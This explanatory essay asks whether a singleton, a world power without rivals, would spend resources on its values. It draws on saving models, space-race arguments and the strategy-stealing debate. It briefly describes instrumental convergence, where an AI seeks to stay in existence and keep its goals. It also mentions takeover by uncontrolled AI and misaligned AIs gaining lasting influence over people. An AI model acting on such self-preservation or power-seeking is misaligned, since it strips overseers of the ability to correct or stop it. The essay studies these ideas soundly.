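# Would a world power without rivals spend its resources on what it values?

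## What is a singleton, and why might the end of competition free its resources?

A singleton is a world order in which one decision-making agency stands at the highest level and no rival can threaten it. Nick Bostrom (2005) introduced the term in this sense in *What is a Singleton?*, and writers on the long-term future have since used it to ask what would happen if competition among states, firms and other powers ended. One hope is that a power without rivals could stop accumulating weapons, wealth and territory and spend its resources on what it values. It might not do so, because the end of rivalry removes one reason for accumulating but may leave others.

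Bostrom defines a singleton as a power that can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government that taxes the whole planet but could fall to a coup next year is not a singleton. A secure world government on Earth is not one either if independent space colonies or alien civilisations are within reach. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

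A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine so strong that nothing else could thwart its plans. Bostrom also counts two arrangements that need no ruler. In the first, all advanced individuals and cultures come to hold fundamentally the same values, and so together make up one agency in his broad sense. In the second, a moral code enforces itself, for example by telling its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people have adopted the code and can check on one another well enough, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code spreads to everyone. If it is also prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across world society, the result is a singleton.

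A singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. It doesn't have to resemble a large, rigid human bureaucracy that keeps extending its own powers. A machine singleton might guarantee security and a few other background conditions and otherwise be almost undetectable in daily life.

On Bostrom's account, these orders can all solve global coordination problems, which are roughly cases where parties acting separately produce a result they could avoid by acting together. His examples are arms races, which are costly even when no war follows, and a scramble for space that burns up the resources it is meant to win. The drawback is that everything depends on a single order. In a divided world, a state with ruinous institutions falls behind its neighbours, loses some of its people and takes in foreign ideas. A singleton with such institutions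 would face none of these pressures, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, treat this sort of permanence as a reason to care about more than survival, because how values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in can also substantially shape the long-term future.

The definition doesn't specify how much a singleton must spend to stay supreme. A singleton could need a thousandth of its income to hold its position or nine tenths of it, and it would have far more left over in the first case.

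### Spending and reinvesting

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. Common examples are money, energy and security. For a bakery owner who loves sailing, sailing is a final goal and the bakery's profits are instrumental. Each month she can put the profits into a second oven, a stronger lock or a reserve against a bad winter, or she can use them to go sailing. The first three are reinvestment, because they use resources to get more resources, capacity or security. Sailing is spending, because the money goes towards her final goal and can no longer be used for growth or defence.

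Now a competitor opens across the street. He never takes a day off and puts all his profits back into his shop. If she keeps sailing as much as before, he will undercut her and she may lose both the bakery and the boat, so she sails less. If he later closes down, she no longer has that reason to stay ashore.

Much stranger agents face the same choice. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another that wants only to calculate more digits of pi. If the goal lies in the future, either agent has reason to stay in existence and keep its goal unchanged, because an agent that still exists and still has the goal is more likely to achieve it. He calls this pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range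 of situations.

An observer therefore learns little about an agent's final goals by watching it accumulate resources, since a saint and an agent that only wants to count grains of sand would secure themselves in much the same way. It also follows that instrumental reasons last only as long as the circumstances that produce them. An agent that no longer has rivals should lose at least some of its reasons to arm and grow. The hope that a singleton would spend its resources on what it values depends on how many of those reasons disappear.

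### How competition could remove what people value

The argument that only a singleton could keep spending on what it values in the long run comes from *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004). Bostrom questions the belief that evolution, having produced minds and culture, will go on leading somewhere good. He argues only that nobody has strong grounds for confidence that free competition won't end badly, and he describes two ways in which it might.

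In the scenario of the mindless outsourcers, people learn to "upload" minds by scanning a brain in fine detail and running it as software. Uploads can copy themselves, and engineers learn to separate minds into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload can then rent a module to do its arithmetic, later one for language, and eventually one that makes the decisions about its own life. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves lose out over time to more efficient competitors. The result could be a very complex and wealthy society in which nothing is conscious. Bostrom objects to this world because nobody is there to benefit from the wealth, not because silicon has replaced flesh.

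In the other scenario, all work and no fun, beings remain conscious but lose most of what makes consciousness worth having. Humour, love, games, art and friendship were useful, or at least harmless, in the human past. But perhaps the fittest workers of the future will do nothing but repetitive drudgery for tiny improvements in some measure of output.

Bostrom argues that the present is a poor guide to either story, though both sound far-fetched in a rich society where people take holidays. Human desires have not adapted to human circumstances. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks, for example, and very few men want that. Average income is high because the economy has long grown faster than the population. Uploads could reverse this, because they can copy themselves almost at once and their numbers might double in days or less. Even a civilisation spreading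 in every direction at the speed of light adds resources only at a rate of about *t*², where *t* is time, while unchecked copying grows like *e* to the power *t*, so the population eventually outgrows the resources. Income per head then drops towards subsistence, which leaves nothing for leisure.

Bostrom doubts that play and beauty would survive as advertisement, as the peacock's tail does because only a fit bird can grow one, though he cannot rule it out. Much natural display serves sexual selection, and uploads may reproduce by copying instead. An auditor who inspects a mind directly could certify its qualities using fewer resources than the mind would need to demonstrate them through a poem. Many extravagant displays also have no value in themselves. The Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, for example, publicly destroyed accumulated wealth in contests between chiefs.

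If competition does tend this way, Bostrom sees two possible remedies. The first is to prevent the ruthless types from arising. Error-correcting codes could stop random mutation in software minds, but only freezing society altogether would stop minds from changing as they learn, grow and swap modules. Besides, some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure for an advantage, and it is hard to see an ethical way of removing them. Prevention can therefore play only a supporting part. The second remedy is to change the fitness function, the relation between an agent's traits and its success in multiplying. A society might tax outsourcing and subsidise what he calls eudaemonic agents, those that keep their consciousness and still do things for their own sake.

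Bostrom gives three reasons for supporting eudaemonic lives with a tax instead of relying on a free market, where people who value such lives could pay for them and each person could divide resources between "consumption" and "investment" as he or she liked. First, more productive agents may rob the others, by force or by buying legislation, and will in any case reach unclaimed resources in space first. Second, over long periods some eudaemonic agents or their descendants will lose their eudaemonic tastes, and their numbers will shrink unless as many other agents acquire them. Third, the continued existence of such lives is a public good. A million people may all want it, but nobody contributes because each knows that his or her own contribution makes no difference.

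A country that adopts the tax deliberately makes itself less productive. Countries without the tax outgrow it, so the selection it suppressed at home returns as selection among countries. A government that foresees this may drop the tax even without being defeated. A singleton has no outside competitors, so no selection at a higher level can penalise it for failing to maximise output.

That last step seems right, given the premises, but it shows only that no outsider would punish a singleton for spending. It does not follow that a singleton will spend, and Bostrom writes throughout about what one *could* do. He adds that creating one might raise the risk of a global and permanent tyranny. A singleton's freedom to spend also depends on order at home, because it has to keep regulating its own population to prevent internal challenges, and that takes resources.

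### Waste that everyone regrets, and values that win

Competition can destroy what people value in two ways, and a singleton has to treat them differently. One way is through waste. In an arms race, each state builds weapons because the other does, though both would rather have small arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere. A binding agreement would leave both better off, but it requires trust and enforcement, which a singleton supplies.

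The largest-scale example is a race to colonise the stars, which the economist Robin Hanson modelled in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). His colonists land at an "oasis" such as a star, grow there, and then launch "seeds" towards other oases. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first to arrive gets it. If *x* is the distance from one colony to the next and *T* is the time between their foundings, the colonists advance at speed *x/T*. *G* is the number of seeds from one oasis that survive the journey. If *G* is above 1 at the front, a few colonists can leave a little sooner or fly a little further, accept fewer survivors, and still pull ahead. Their descendants then become the new front. This continues until *x/T* reaches the highest value at which *G* is still at least 1. At that point an average of one seed from each oasis survives, and the colonists have used their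 growth at each stop to keep up with the race.

How much of the available resources competition would use up is open to dispute. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* assumes that settlers travel in short hops, so selection has many generations to act on. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe fast, contrasts this with a model of long-range settlement that needs few generations and limited resources. However, that model does not optimise for speed, and the paper allows that competition among the settlers might lead to other strategies.

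Coordination can end arms races and star races as long as the racers want something other than the race. But competition can also favour some values over others. An agent that values growth for its own sake (often called a locust in the literature) gains nothing from a treaty for slower, thriftier expansion, because it never counted the burned resources as a loss. Similarly, a party that refuses to lie, or that has frail people to protect, is at a disadvantage against an opponent without those constraints, and the opponent has no wish to negotiate its advantage away. Coordination cannot remove a disadvantage that lies in the values themselves. In these cases a singleton can only keep the advantaged types from arising or growing strong, which requires control over agents who have not consented to it.

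Hanson's race shows how one problem can turn into the other. He assumes that colonists' values are diverse or changeable, so the front comes to be held by those who behave as staying there requires. A race that everyone regrets at the start may therefore end with nobody who regrets it enough to sign a treaty to end it. This lends some weight to the remark in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) that whether our descendants strip their surroundings or conserve them depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

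A more hopeful view, called the "strategy-stealing" assumption, is that good values need not be a handicap. An agent with good aims can copy whatever its rival does to gain resources, and differ only in how it finally uses them. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* argues against this assumption using a small game. (Consequentialists judge actions only by their outcomes, and so should be the most willing to copy.) Player A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and mutual ruin at 0. Player B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can pass, surrender or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of victory and a 40% chance of ruin for both. If A passes, B has the same options. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

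Working backwards, we start with B, which will press because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can foresee this, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrender is worth 2. A therefore surrenders, although it has the same button and the first move. This result depends on the values chosen, and if A valued B's victory at 1.7, it would press. But the game blurs the line between waste and disadvantage, because the two sides avoid ruin and the side that minds ruin more makes the concession. Some agreements that prevent waste will be on the reckless party's terms, and a singleton founded on such an agreement would start with that party's goals.

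### Other ways to stop the pressure

The world could also escape competition without a singleton. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. His historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support larger populations, and they tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced, and humanity never decided to make the change.

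Assadi names three conditions, any one of which could in principle stop pressure of this kind:

- A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that people do not want.
- Strong multilateral coordination could achieve the same without a central ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They did the monitoring and enforcing themselves.
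- A strong defensive advantage would let each community ignore its competitors. Before long-distance navigation, the sea gave some island foragers, perhaps including the Andamanese, protection of this sort.

If all three are missing, he finds it difficult to see how humanity could avoid a future that it did not choose. The probability of an evolutionary future is therefore at least the product of three probabilities: that there is no world government, that there is no strong coordination given no world government, and that there is no strong defensive advantage given neither of the others. For illustration, if each factor is one half, the probability is at least one in eight. To get this lower bound below 1% with three equal factors, each has to be about one in five. The bound is an adequate check on overconfidence, but it assumes that nothing else could stop the pressure, and it sets aside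 extinction and a seizure of power by uncontrolled AI.

World government and strong coordination both overlap with the singleton, since Bostrom's definition includes self-enforcing codes as well as governments, and Assadi concedes that the boundary between the two conditions is fuzzy. Under defensive advantage, however, many powers are each secure from attack and free to spend their resources, so freedom from competition can exist without rule by a single agency.

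Assadi stresses that a world government makes a chosen future possible but doesn't guarantee it. The government might not last, and even a million years of rule would cover only a tiny fraction of the time for which the Earth will support life. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that Earth-originating life will eventually form a singleton, and points to the long progression from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. Assadi notes the same progression, but adds that no state has ever ruled the whole world.

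Even if a singleton does form and lasts, we still have to ask whether it is free to spend its resources, whether it wants to, and what it would spend them on. The same questions apply to the baker once her competitor has closed for good. She may still be unable to go sailing because the roof leaks, because she cannot be sure that nobody else will open across the street, or because her staff would empty the till while she was away. She may be able to go but find that after thirty years she no longer cares for the sea and likes watching the takings rise. Or she may go, and spend the money on something her neighbours think worthless or cruel.

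## When would an agent without rivals do best to stop investing and start spending?

Suppose the baker is free to go sailing and still loves the sea. She has to decide when to go, because buying a second oven this summer might pay for three summers of sailing later. But if she reasons this way every year, she will never go sailing. An agent that rules a world without rivals has the same problem, which economists call the optimal saving problem.

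### Ramsey's rule

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. His nation resembles a singleton at peace. It lasts forever, its numbers and tastes never change, no generation selfishly consumes what earlier ones saved, and no disaster destroys its capital. Ramsey added up enjoyment over all future time and gave enjoyment in a thousand years the same weight as enjoyment today. He wrote that counting later enjoyment for less is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination".

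Over an endless future, many plans give infinite total enjoyment, so the total cannot rank them. Ramsey avoided this problem by assuming a highest rate of enjoyment that the nation can reach or at least approach, which he called Bliss. The nation then tries to minimize its total shortfall from Bliss over all time. It must save enough to reach or approach Bliss, because otherwise the total shortfall is infinite. Saving more gets it closer to Bliss sooner but leaves less to enjoy in the meantime.

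The economist John Maynard Keynes showed Ramsey a short way to find the right balance. Suppose the nation is saving *z* pounds a year and considers saving one pound less. It gains the enjoyment that one more pound of spending brings now. But it reaches every later stage of its progress 1/*z* of a year late, and so loses 1/*z* of a year's worth of the gap between Bliss and its present enjoyment. On the best plan the gain and the loss are equal, which gives the rule:

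rate of saving × value of one more pound of spending = Bliss − present rate of enjoyment

Ramsey illustrated this with a family that has £500 a year. He set its enjoyment at 3 if it spends £200 and at 8, the level of Bliss, if it spends £5,000. At £200 the family is 5 short of Bliss, and spending one more pound would add about 1/60 to its enjoyment, so it should save 5 ÷ 1/60 = £300. That is 60% of its income, which Ramsey conceded was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

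Under this rule, saving stops at Bliss, which can be reached either because more capital would no longer raise income or leisure, or because people already have all the enjoyment they are capable of. A singleton with bounded value, meaning that further resources add less and less up to a ceiling, would therefore stop accumulating if it could reach its ceiling with finite resources, even if it were not impatient. If it could only approach the ceiling, it would keep saving forever while also spending more and more.

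Some agents have no ceiling on the value they can gain. Bostrom's machine that wants more digits of pi could value each further digit equally, however many it already has, so its value would be linear in digits. Ramsey also set aside "future wars and earthquakes", which he thought the most serious omission from his theory. The three cases below change these assumptions one or two at a time. Their figures are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates.

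### Linear value with a fixed end date

Suppose an agent with linear value knows that its world will end in year *T*. It owns durable equipment, such as solar collectors, and each unit produces *r* units of output a year. The agent can turn a unit of output into one more unit of equipment or spend it on its final goal. It cannot spend the equipment itself.

In year *t*, a unit of output is worth 1 if the agent spends it. If the agent invests it, the new equipment produces *r* a year for the remaining *T* − *t* years, or *r*(*T* − *t*) in all. Investing is better when *r*(*T* − *t*) is more than 1, which means when more than 1/*r* years remain. Early on, investing is better still, because the agent can also reinvest what the new equipment produces. So the agent reinvests everything until year *T* − 1/*r* and spends everything from then on. It never splits its output between the two, because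 with linear value the best use of one unit is the best use of all the others.

Suppose *r* is 2% a year, *T* is 1,000 years, and the agent starts with one unit of equipment. It does best to switch in year 950. By then its stock has grown to *e*^(0.02 × 950), or about 180 million units, and spending 2% of that a year for 50 years comes to about 180 million units. If it had spent all its output from the start, it would have spent 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units. Switching somewhat early or late still allows far more spending than never investing. The total is about 130 million units if it switches in year 900 and about 80 million if it switches in year 990.

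The agent does best to invest everything until the last 50 years, whether the world lasts a thousand years or a million, so in a long history it accumulates almost the whole time. If it could also consume its equipment, it would wait until the last moment and consume the whole stock at once.

Ramsey found a more gradual version of this pattern for a person who has a limited lifespan and gets less enjoyment from each additional unit of spending. If the person lives long enough, "to begin with there is saving, and subsequently splashing". Spending rises throughout life, and towards the end the person draws down the savings to the amount intended for heirs.

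Some insects follow a similar schedule. Many wasp and bumblebee colonies last one season. The workers gather food and help raise the young, but they die when the season ends, and only the young queens survive to found new colonies. In the saving problem, workers correspond to capital, and new queens and males, the "reproductives", correspond to spending. Macevicz and Oster built the classical model of this choice, and *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* reworks it in steps of one day. A thesis on the same problem, *Optimal time–energy allocation and the evolution of colony demography among eusocial insects*, finds that a colony does best to invest in growth until about one generation before the end of the season, then put everything into reproductives. This result assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the resources produce twice as many offspring.

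The formula is nearly the same too. In *Sex‐allocation conflict and sexual selection throughout the lifespan of eusocial colonies*, the switch comes at *T* − 1/*b*, where 1/*b* is roughly the time a worker takes to help produce one offspring. This holds if workers and reproductives die at about the same rate and either the queen or the workers have sole control. With mixed control and a queen that mates only once, the switch comes at *T* − 3/(2*b*), so the colony stops growing sooner. *How competition between overlapping generations can influence optimal egg-laying strategies* reports that field observations match the broad pattern, in which the number of workers grows and then falls.

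Wasps don't calculate this schedule. Natural selection produced it, because colonies that kept to a worse one left fewer queens. Unlike a singleton, the colonies have competitors, but the schedule follows from growth and a deadline, so an agent with linear value would keep to it even if no other agents existed.

### Linear value with a constant danger

A real singleton would probably not know when its world will end. Suppose instead that there is no end date, but that each year brings a small chance *h*, called the hazard rate, of losing everything. Assume for now that the agent cannot change *h*, although an agent that could use resources to lower it would have a further reason to keep some back.

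The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) points out that a hazard rate enters the calculation as a discount rate does. A unit of spending *t* years from now counts for *e*^(−*ht*), the agent's chance of surviving to enjoy it. If the hazard rate *h* is constant, the agent can always expect to last another 1/*h* years. A unit of output invested in equipment that produces *r* a year is therefore worth *r*/*h*, compared with 1 if the agent spends it now. The agent invests while *r* is above *h* and switches to spending when the return on new investment falls to *h*.

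Returns will probably fall, because an agent will usually take the best opportunities first and because Bostrom's geometric limit on expansion into space also applies. At a steady speed, the volume within reach grows by a fraction of about 3/*t* in year *t*, which is 3% in year 100 but only 0.03% in year 10,000.

For illustration, suppose that returns on new investment start at 2% a year and halve every 500 years. An agent facing a hazard of 1 in 14,000 a year switches to spending after about 4,100 years, while one facing a hazard of 1 in a million switches after about 7,100. The safer agent waits longer because it has more time to enjoy the proceeds. In this example, security therefore delays spending, contrary to the hope that it would free a singleton's resources.

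By year 4,100 the agent's yearly output has grown by a factor of about 1.75 million, and investing for another 3,000 years raises it by only about 5% more. The longer wait is still worthwhile for an agent that expects to last a million years, since it gives up 0.3% of that time for a permanent gain of 5%. The agent in more danger switches to spending earlier, but it still has about a one in four chance of losing everything before it has spent anything.

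These dates also depend on the assumption that old equipment keeps the yield it had when the agent built it and only new equipment is poorer. If the yield of the whole stock instead halves every 500 years, a new machine loses about 0.14% of its yield each year, and the agent has to add this loss to the hazard when it decides whether to build. Because the loss is much larger than either hazard, the switch comes after about 1,900 years in both cases, and the safer agent waits only a few decades longer. The result that greater safety does not bring the switch forward is therefore fairly robust, but how far it delays the switch depends on how investments age.

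If returns always stayed above the hazard rate, an agent with linear value would have no best time to start spending, because it could always expect more from waiting a little longer.

### Diminishing value

Most people value each additional unit of resources less than the one before. A second boat adds less to the baker's life than the first did. Economists often represent this with logarithmic value, where each doubling of spending adds the same amount of value, so going from one unit to two is worth as much as going from a million to two million. The first units then matter so much that the agent starts spending some of its resources at once.

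How much it spends depends on a number that economists write as σ, which measures how quickly extra spending loses its worth. If spending rises by 1%, the worth of one more unit falls by about σ%. Logarithmic value has σ = 1, and linear value has σ = 0. An agent that waits a year before spending a unit gains the return *r*. It loses *h* through the danger that it won't survive, and it loses σ*g* because its spending grows at the rate *g* and the unit will be worth less to it by then. On the best plan these balance:

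*r* = *h* + σ*g*

This equation, the Ramsey rule, fixes how fast spending should grow but not where it should start. To find the starting level, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a constant return and adds the condition that the stock must grow at the same rate as spending. If the stock grew more slowly, the agent would eventually run out. If it grew faster, the agent would be piling up capital that it never used. An agent that saves a share *s* of its output has a stock that grows at *sr*, and so

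*s* = (*r* − *h*)/(σ*r*)

With logarithmic value, a constant return of 2% and a hazard of 1 in 14,000, for example, the agent saves 99.64% of its output and spends about 0.36%. Its spending grows by almost 2% a year and doubles about every 35 years. After some 280 years, it is spending as much each year as its entire output at the start, while still saving 99.64% of its current output. A lower hazard makes the agent save more in this case too. If the hazard is one in a million, it spends only 0.005% of its output.

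Here the agent shifts gradually from investing to spending. If the return on the whole stock halves every 500 years, the share of output that the agent spends doubles every 500 years, from 0.36% at the start to 0.7% in year 500 and 1.4% in year 1,000. It reaches 100% after about 4,100 years.

In this formula, the results depend far more on σ, which sets how steeply value falls off, than on how safe the agent is. If σ is 2 instead of 1, the agent spends about half of its output from the first year, whether the hazard is 1 in 14,000 or one in a million. When σ is above 1, value has a ceiling, which logarithmic value (σ = 1) lacks. So a singleton with bounded value of this kind would spend a substantial share early on, while one with logarithmic value would look to an outsider very much like one with linear value for a long time.

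Human economists already disagree about these numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the values that three economists chose for their work on climate change and applies them to an economy with a return of 5%. The nation should save 67% of its output with William Cline's values (σ = 1.5 and no discounting), 40% with William Nordhaus's (σ = 1 and a discount rate of 3% a year), and 98% with Nicholas Stern's (σ = 1 and a discount rate of 0.1% a year). The entry calls the last figure outlandish, since countries with very high saving in recent years have saved 40–45%. Saving 98% would leave even a very poor generation with 2% of its output, which is a fair objection to the plan for human beings but might not be one for a machine that had nobody to feed.

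### How patient would the agent have to be?

All three agents above are perfectly patient: they value a unit of value the same whenever it comes, and discount later spending only for the chance that it never happens. Even mild impatience can change the results a great deal. If each agent also discounted the future by 1% a year simply because it is the future, the agent with a fixed end date would switch in year 931 instead of year 950. But the agent that faces a constant danger of 1 in 14,000 would switch after about 500 years instead of 4,100, and the agent with logarithmic value would immediately spend half of its output instead of 0.36%. An agent with linear value that discounts by more than 2%, the highest return available to it, never invests.

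So it matters a good deal whether a singleton would be patient. Most philosophers have sided with Ramsey, while most economists have favoured some discounting. Perfect patience also leads to a mathematical difficulty when the future is endless and certain. The economist David Gale gave the example of a cake that never spoils or grows. If each extra bite adds less value than the last, equal slices are best, but dividing the cake equally among infinitely many generations leaves each with nothing, which is the worst plan available. Results by Tjalling Koopmans, Peter Diamond and Menahem Yaari go further. They show that a numerical ranking of endless futures has to give some generations more weight than others if it always counts it as an improvement when one generation gains and no other loses, and if small changes in well-being never make it jump.

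These results don't show that a singleton would be impatient in practice. A hazard of one in a trillion a year would be enough for Gale's cake problem to have a best plan, and an agent with that hazard and a good return on investment would still wait a very long time before spending.

Ramsey gives a reason to expect patient owners even without a war or a takeover. He imagined a country of families that live for ever and differ only in how much they discount the future. The patient families save and the impatient ones borrow until society splits into "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". If a singleton lets its members save and lend freely, its resources will drift towards those most willing to wait. The thrifty in Ramsey's story eventually spend because they have a Bliss to reach, but members with linear value would have no such point.

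### Would diminishing returns leave the galaxies empty?

If extra resources soon became nearly worthless, a power without rivals might never bother with most of the universe. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) suggests that this explains the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that old civilisations seem likely to exist and yet have left no visible trace. There seems to have been enough time for one to settle the galaxy. Vallstrom estimates that self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach the whole Milky Way from a site near its centre in about 500,000 years.

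Vallstrom uses a stricter definition of diminishing returns than economists do. In economics, returns diminish when each unit adds less than the one before. A benefit that grows like *x*^0.99, where *x* is the amount of resources, meets this definition even though it is almost proportional to *x*. Vallstrom requires the benefit to grow more slowly than every root of *x*, whether the square root or the hundredth root, as the logarithm does. Such a benefit also stays small under any "feasible" amount of further work, in the sense that it still grows more slowly than every root of *x* when squared or raised to the hundredth power.

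Most of the evidence that real benefits follow this pattern comes from humans. People's well-being and life satisfaction rise roughly with the logarithm of their income, and many wealthy nations have passed the point after which using more resources adds very little. Studies also find that research productivity is falling. Repeating an attempt soon adds little too. If each independent attempt has an even chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed 99.9% of the time, and more attempts can raise that by at most 0.1 percentage points.

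Vallstrom also argues that evolution often favours cooperative behaviour, and that the richer a giver is, the less it misses what it shares. Old societies, and the artificial minds that might replace them, would therefore tend to be considerate. They would want a good reason before doing anything as disruptive as building a Kardashev type III society, which uses the energy of an entire galaxy, and they wouldn't have one if returns consistently diminished.

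But logarithmic returns do little to discourage expansion. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, and the natural logarithm of 100 billion is about 25. Vallstrom puts the growth of world income per head since the start of the industrial revolution at about 1,400%, a fifteenfold rise, and the natural logarithm of 15 is about 2.7. If benefit grew with the logarithm of resources at every scale, a people who expanded from one star to the whole galaxy would gain about nine times as much as humanity has gained from industrialisation. This is only an illustration, but it agrees with the saving model, in which a patient agent with logarithmic value reinvests more than 99% of its output. Such an agent would stay at home only if what it values had a ceiling or expansion had a substantial drawback. In Vallstrom's argument, the drawback comes from considerateness towards whatever the expansion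 would disturb, so the argument depends more on its premise about cooperation than on the one about diminishing returns.

That premise is also harder to apply to a singleton. In Vallstrom's main example, a hunter-gatherer who shares a large catch survives a later run of bad luck because the other forager shares in return. A singleton has no equals outside its borders to return the favour. It might inherit consideration for others from its makers, but it would face no outside penalty for losing that trait.

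A deeper problem is that the findings on income measure how much one person gains from having more, and are little evidence about the value of having more people. Someone who thinks that two happy lives are twice as good as one can accept that each person's well-being rises only with the logarithm of income, and still want to fill the galaxy with people on moderate incomes. Value is linear in resources for such an agent. Birth rates have fallen as societies have grown richer, which we would not expect if people generally wanted as many lives as possible, and this gives Vallstrom some support. But the problem arises if even one powerful agent does want this.

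The argument fails if value is linear in resources. A hundred billion stars are then worth a hundred billion times as much as one, which justifies a delay of 500,000 years if the agent is safe enough. At a hazard of one in a million a year, it has about a 61% chance of surviving that long. Even if it spent nothing until its probes had reached the last star, it could expect about 60 billion times as much as it would get by staying at home. Carl Shulman's case for settling space first and turning to one's values afterwards similarly relies on accepting a delay to gain far more resources. At a hazard of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving for 500,000 years is less than one in a trillion. Unless spreading out made it safer, the agent would then do better to stop investing much sooner, although still long after it had left its first star.

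Vallstrom accepts that agents of this kind would have expanded. Utilitarians, who want to increase happiness and reduce suffering wherever they can, would by now have settled the Earth or intervened here. Nobody has, so Vallstrom concludes that old societies are apparently not utilitarian. This inference assumes, as Vallstrom acknowledges, that old societies or advanced artificial minds probably exist or have existed. If there are none within reach, we can't infer from an empty sky what they would value. If there are many, every one of them must have held back, since a single exception with linear value could have filled the galaxy in half a million years.

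## Can it expand first and turn to its values afterwards?

The arithmetic of saving implies that a patient agent with linear value does best to settle a great many stars before it spends any of them on what it values. Carl Shulman proposed a plan of this kind in 2012, in response to the worry that competition in space would leave everything to those who care only about growth. He argued that an agent with better aims can expand as fast as anyone else and pursue those aims once the race is over. A singleton has no race to win, but it too might have to postpone its goals for a very long time and still hold them at the end.

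### Two civilisations in an empty universe

Shulman imagines two neighbouring advanced civilisations that begin to settle an otherwise uninhabited universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible, and they produce much less welfare, or more misery than happiness. If Locusts were bound to take nearly everything, nobody could do much about the loss. But if the two sides split the universe without waste, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all.

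The fastest way to expand is probably with self-copying machines known as von Neumann probes. A Eudaimonian probe can settle a star and send out copies of itself just as a Locust probe does. It differs only in carrying extra instructions to start producing welfare once the probes have reached the most distant galaxies they can.

These instructions would slow it down very little. They could describe the final goal in full, or tell the probe to obey orders that will follow behind the frontier. A probe also needs an artificial intelligence to guide it, astronomical records and a library of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman suggests that the instructions might add one part in a billion to that data. Engines, shielding and factory equipment might outweigh the data storage many times over, so he puts the loss of speed at perhaps a trillionth.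 In the time the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would travel 9,999,999,999.99 light-years, a gap that light crosses in less than four days. Chance events such as meteorite impacts would make far more difference.

The figures are guesses and cover only the burden of carrying the instructions. Even so small a handicap would matter if the race went on long enough. Over a trillion trillion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts would surround them and take virtually everything beyond. But the race is limited because the universe is expanding. Distant galaxies recede faster than near ones, so probes can only ever reach galaxies within some billions of light-years.

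The handicap might also compound with each generation of probes. In an extreme case, each generation advances only ten light-years, so crossing 10 billion light-years takes a billion generations. If the Eudaimonians leave one part in a trillion fewer descendants than the Locusts in each generation, their relative numbers fall by only 0.1% over the whole crossing. At one part in a billion they fall by 63%, and at one part in a million they fall almost to zero. Shulman's conclusion still holds if the handicap is somewhat larger than he guessed, but not if it is a thousand times larger.

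Selection also requires variation. Shulman expects changes of goal to be many orders of magnitude rarer among probes than mutations are in life on Earth, because error-correcting codes can protect a probe's instructions.

He also expects the waste to shrink over time. Locusts stuck behind the frontier might take whole solar systems apart to build rockets with a 1 in 10 trillion chance of catching up. They might dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes, and use what they learned to help the leaders travel a trillionth faster for a while. Early on, the Eudaimonians would do such things too, whenever the extra speed gained more resources than it used up. As the reachable universe fills, fewer stars are left to claim, and the Eudaimonians have no reason to use up the last ones they settle.

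### When copying a rival fails

The general claim behind Shulman's plan is the strategy-stealing assumption, which is named after an argument about games. In some two-player games, an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a winning strategy in such a game, the first player could make any opening move and then "steal" that strategy. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

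In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) applied the idea to competition between humans and artificial intelligences (AIs) that don't share their goals. He assumed that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain about as much "flexible" influence, which they could later use for whatever they want.

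A coalition's size can give it an advantage, as Jessica Taylor showed in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, which deals with games where players in identical positions divide a fixed prize. In one game, each player picks one of *k* options, and those who picked the most popular option share the prize. If a coalition of more than half the players secretly agrees on an option chosen at random, each outsider has a 1/*k* chance of picking it. With 100 options, the outsiders together can expect at most 1% of the prize, even if they are nearly half the players. They can't copy the coalition's strategy, because it works only for a majority.

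Having influence also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Wei Dai pointed out that people may fail to copy a complex strategy because they don't understand it. If people today care too little about the long term, an AI that cares more could gain a lasting advantage. Christiano shared part of this worry and feared that people might hand their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because it seemed a good idea at the time.

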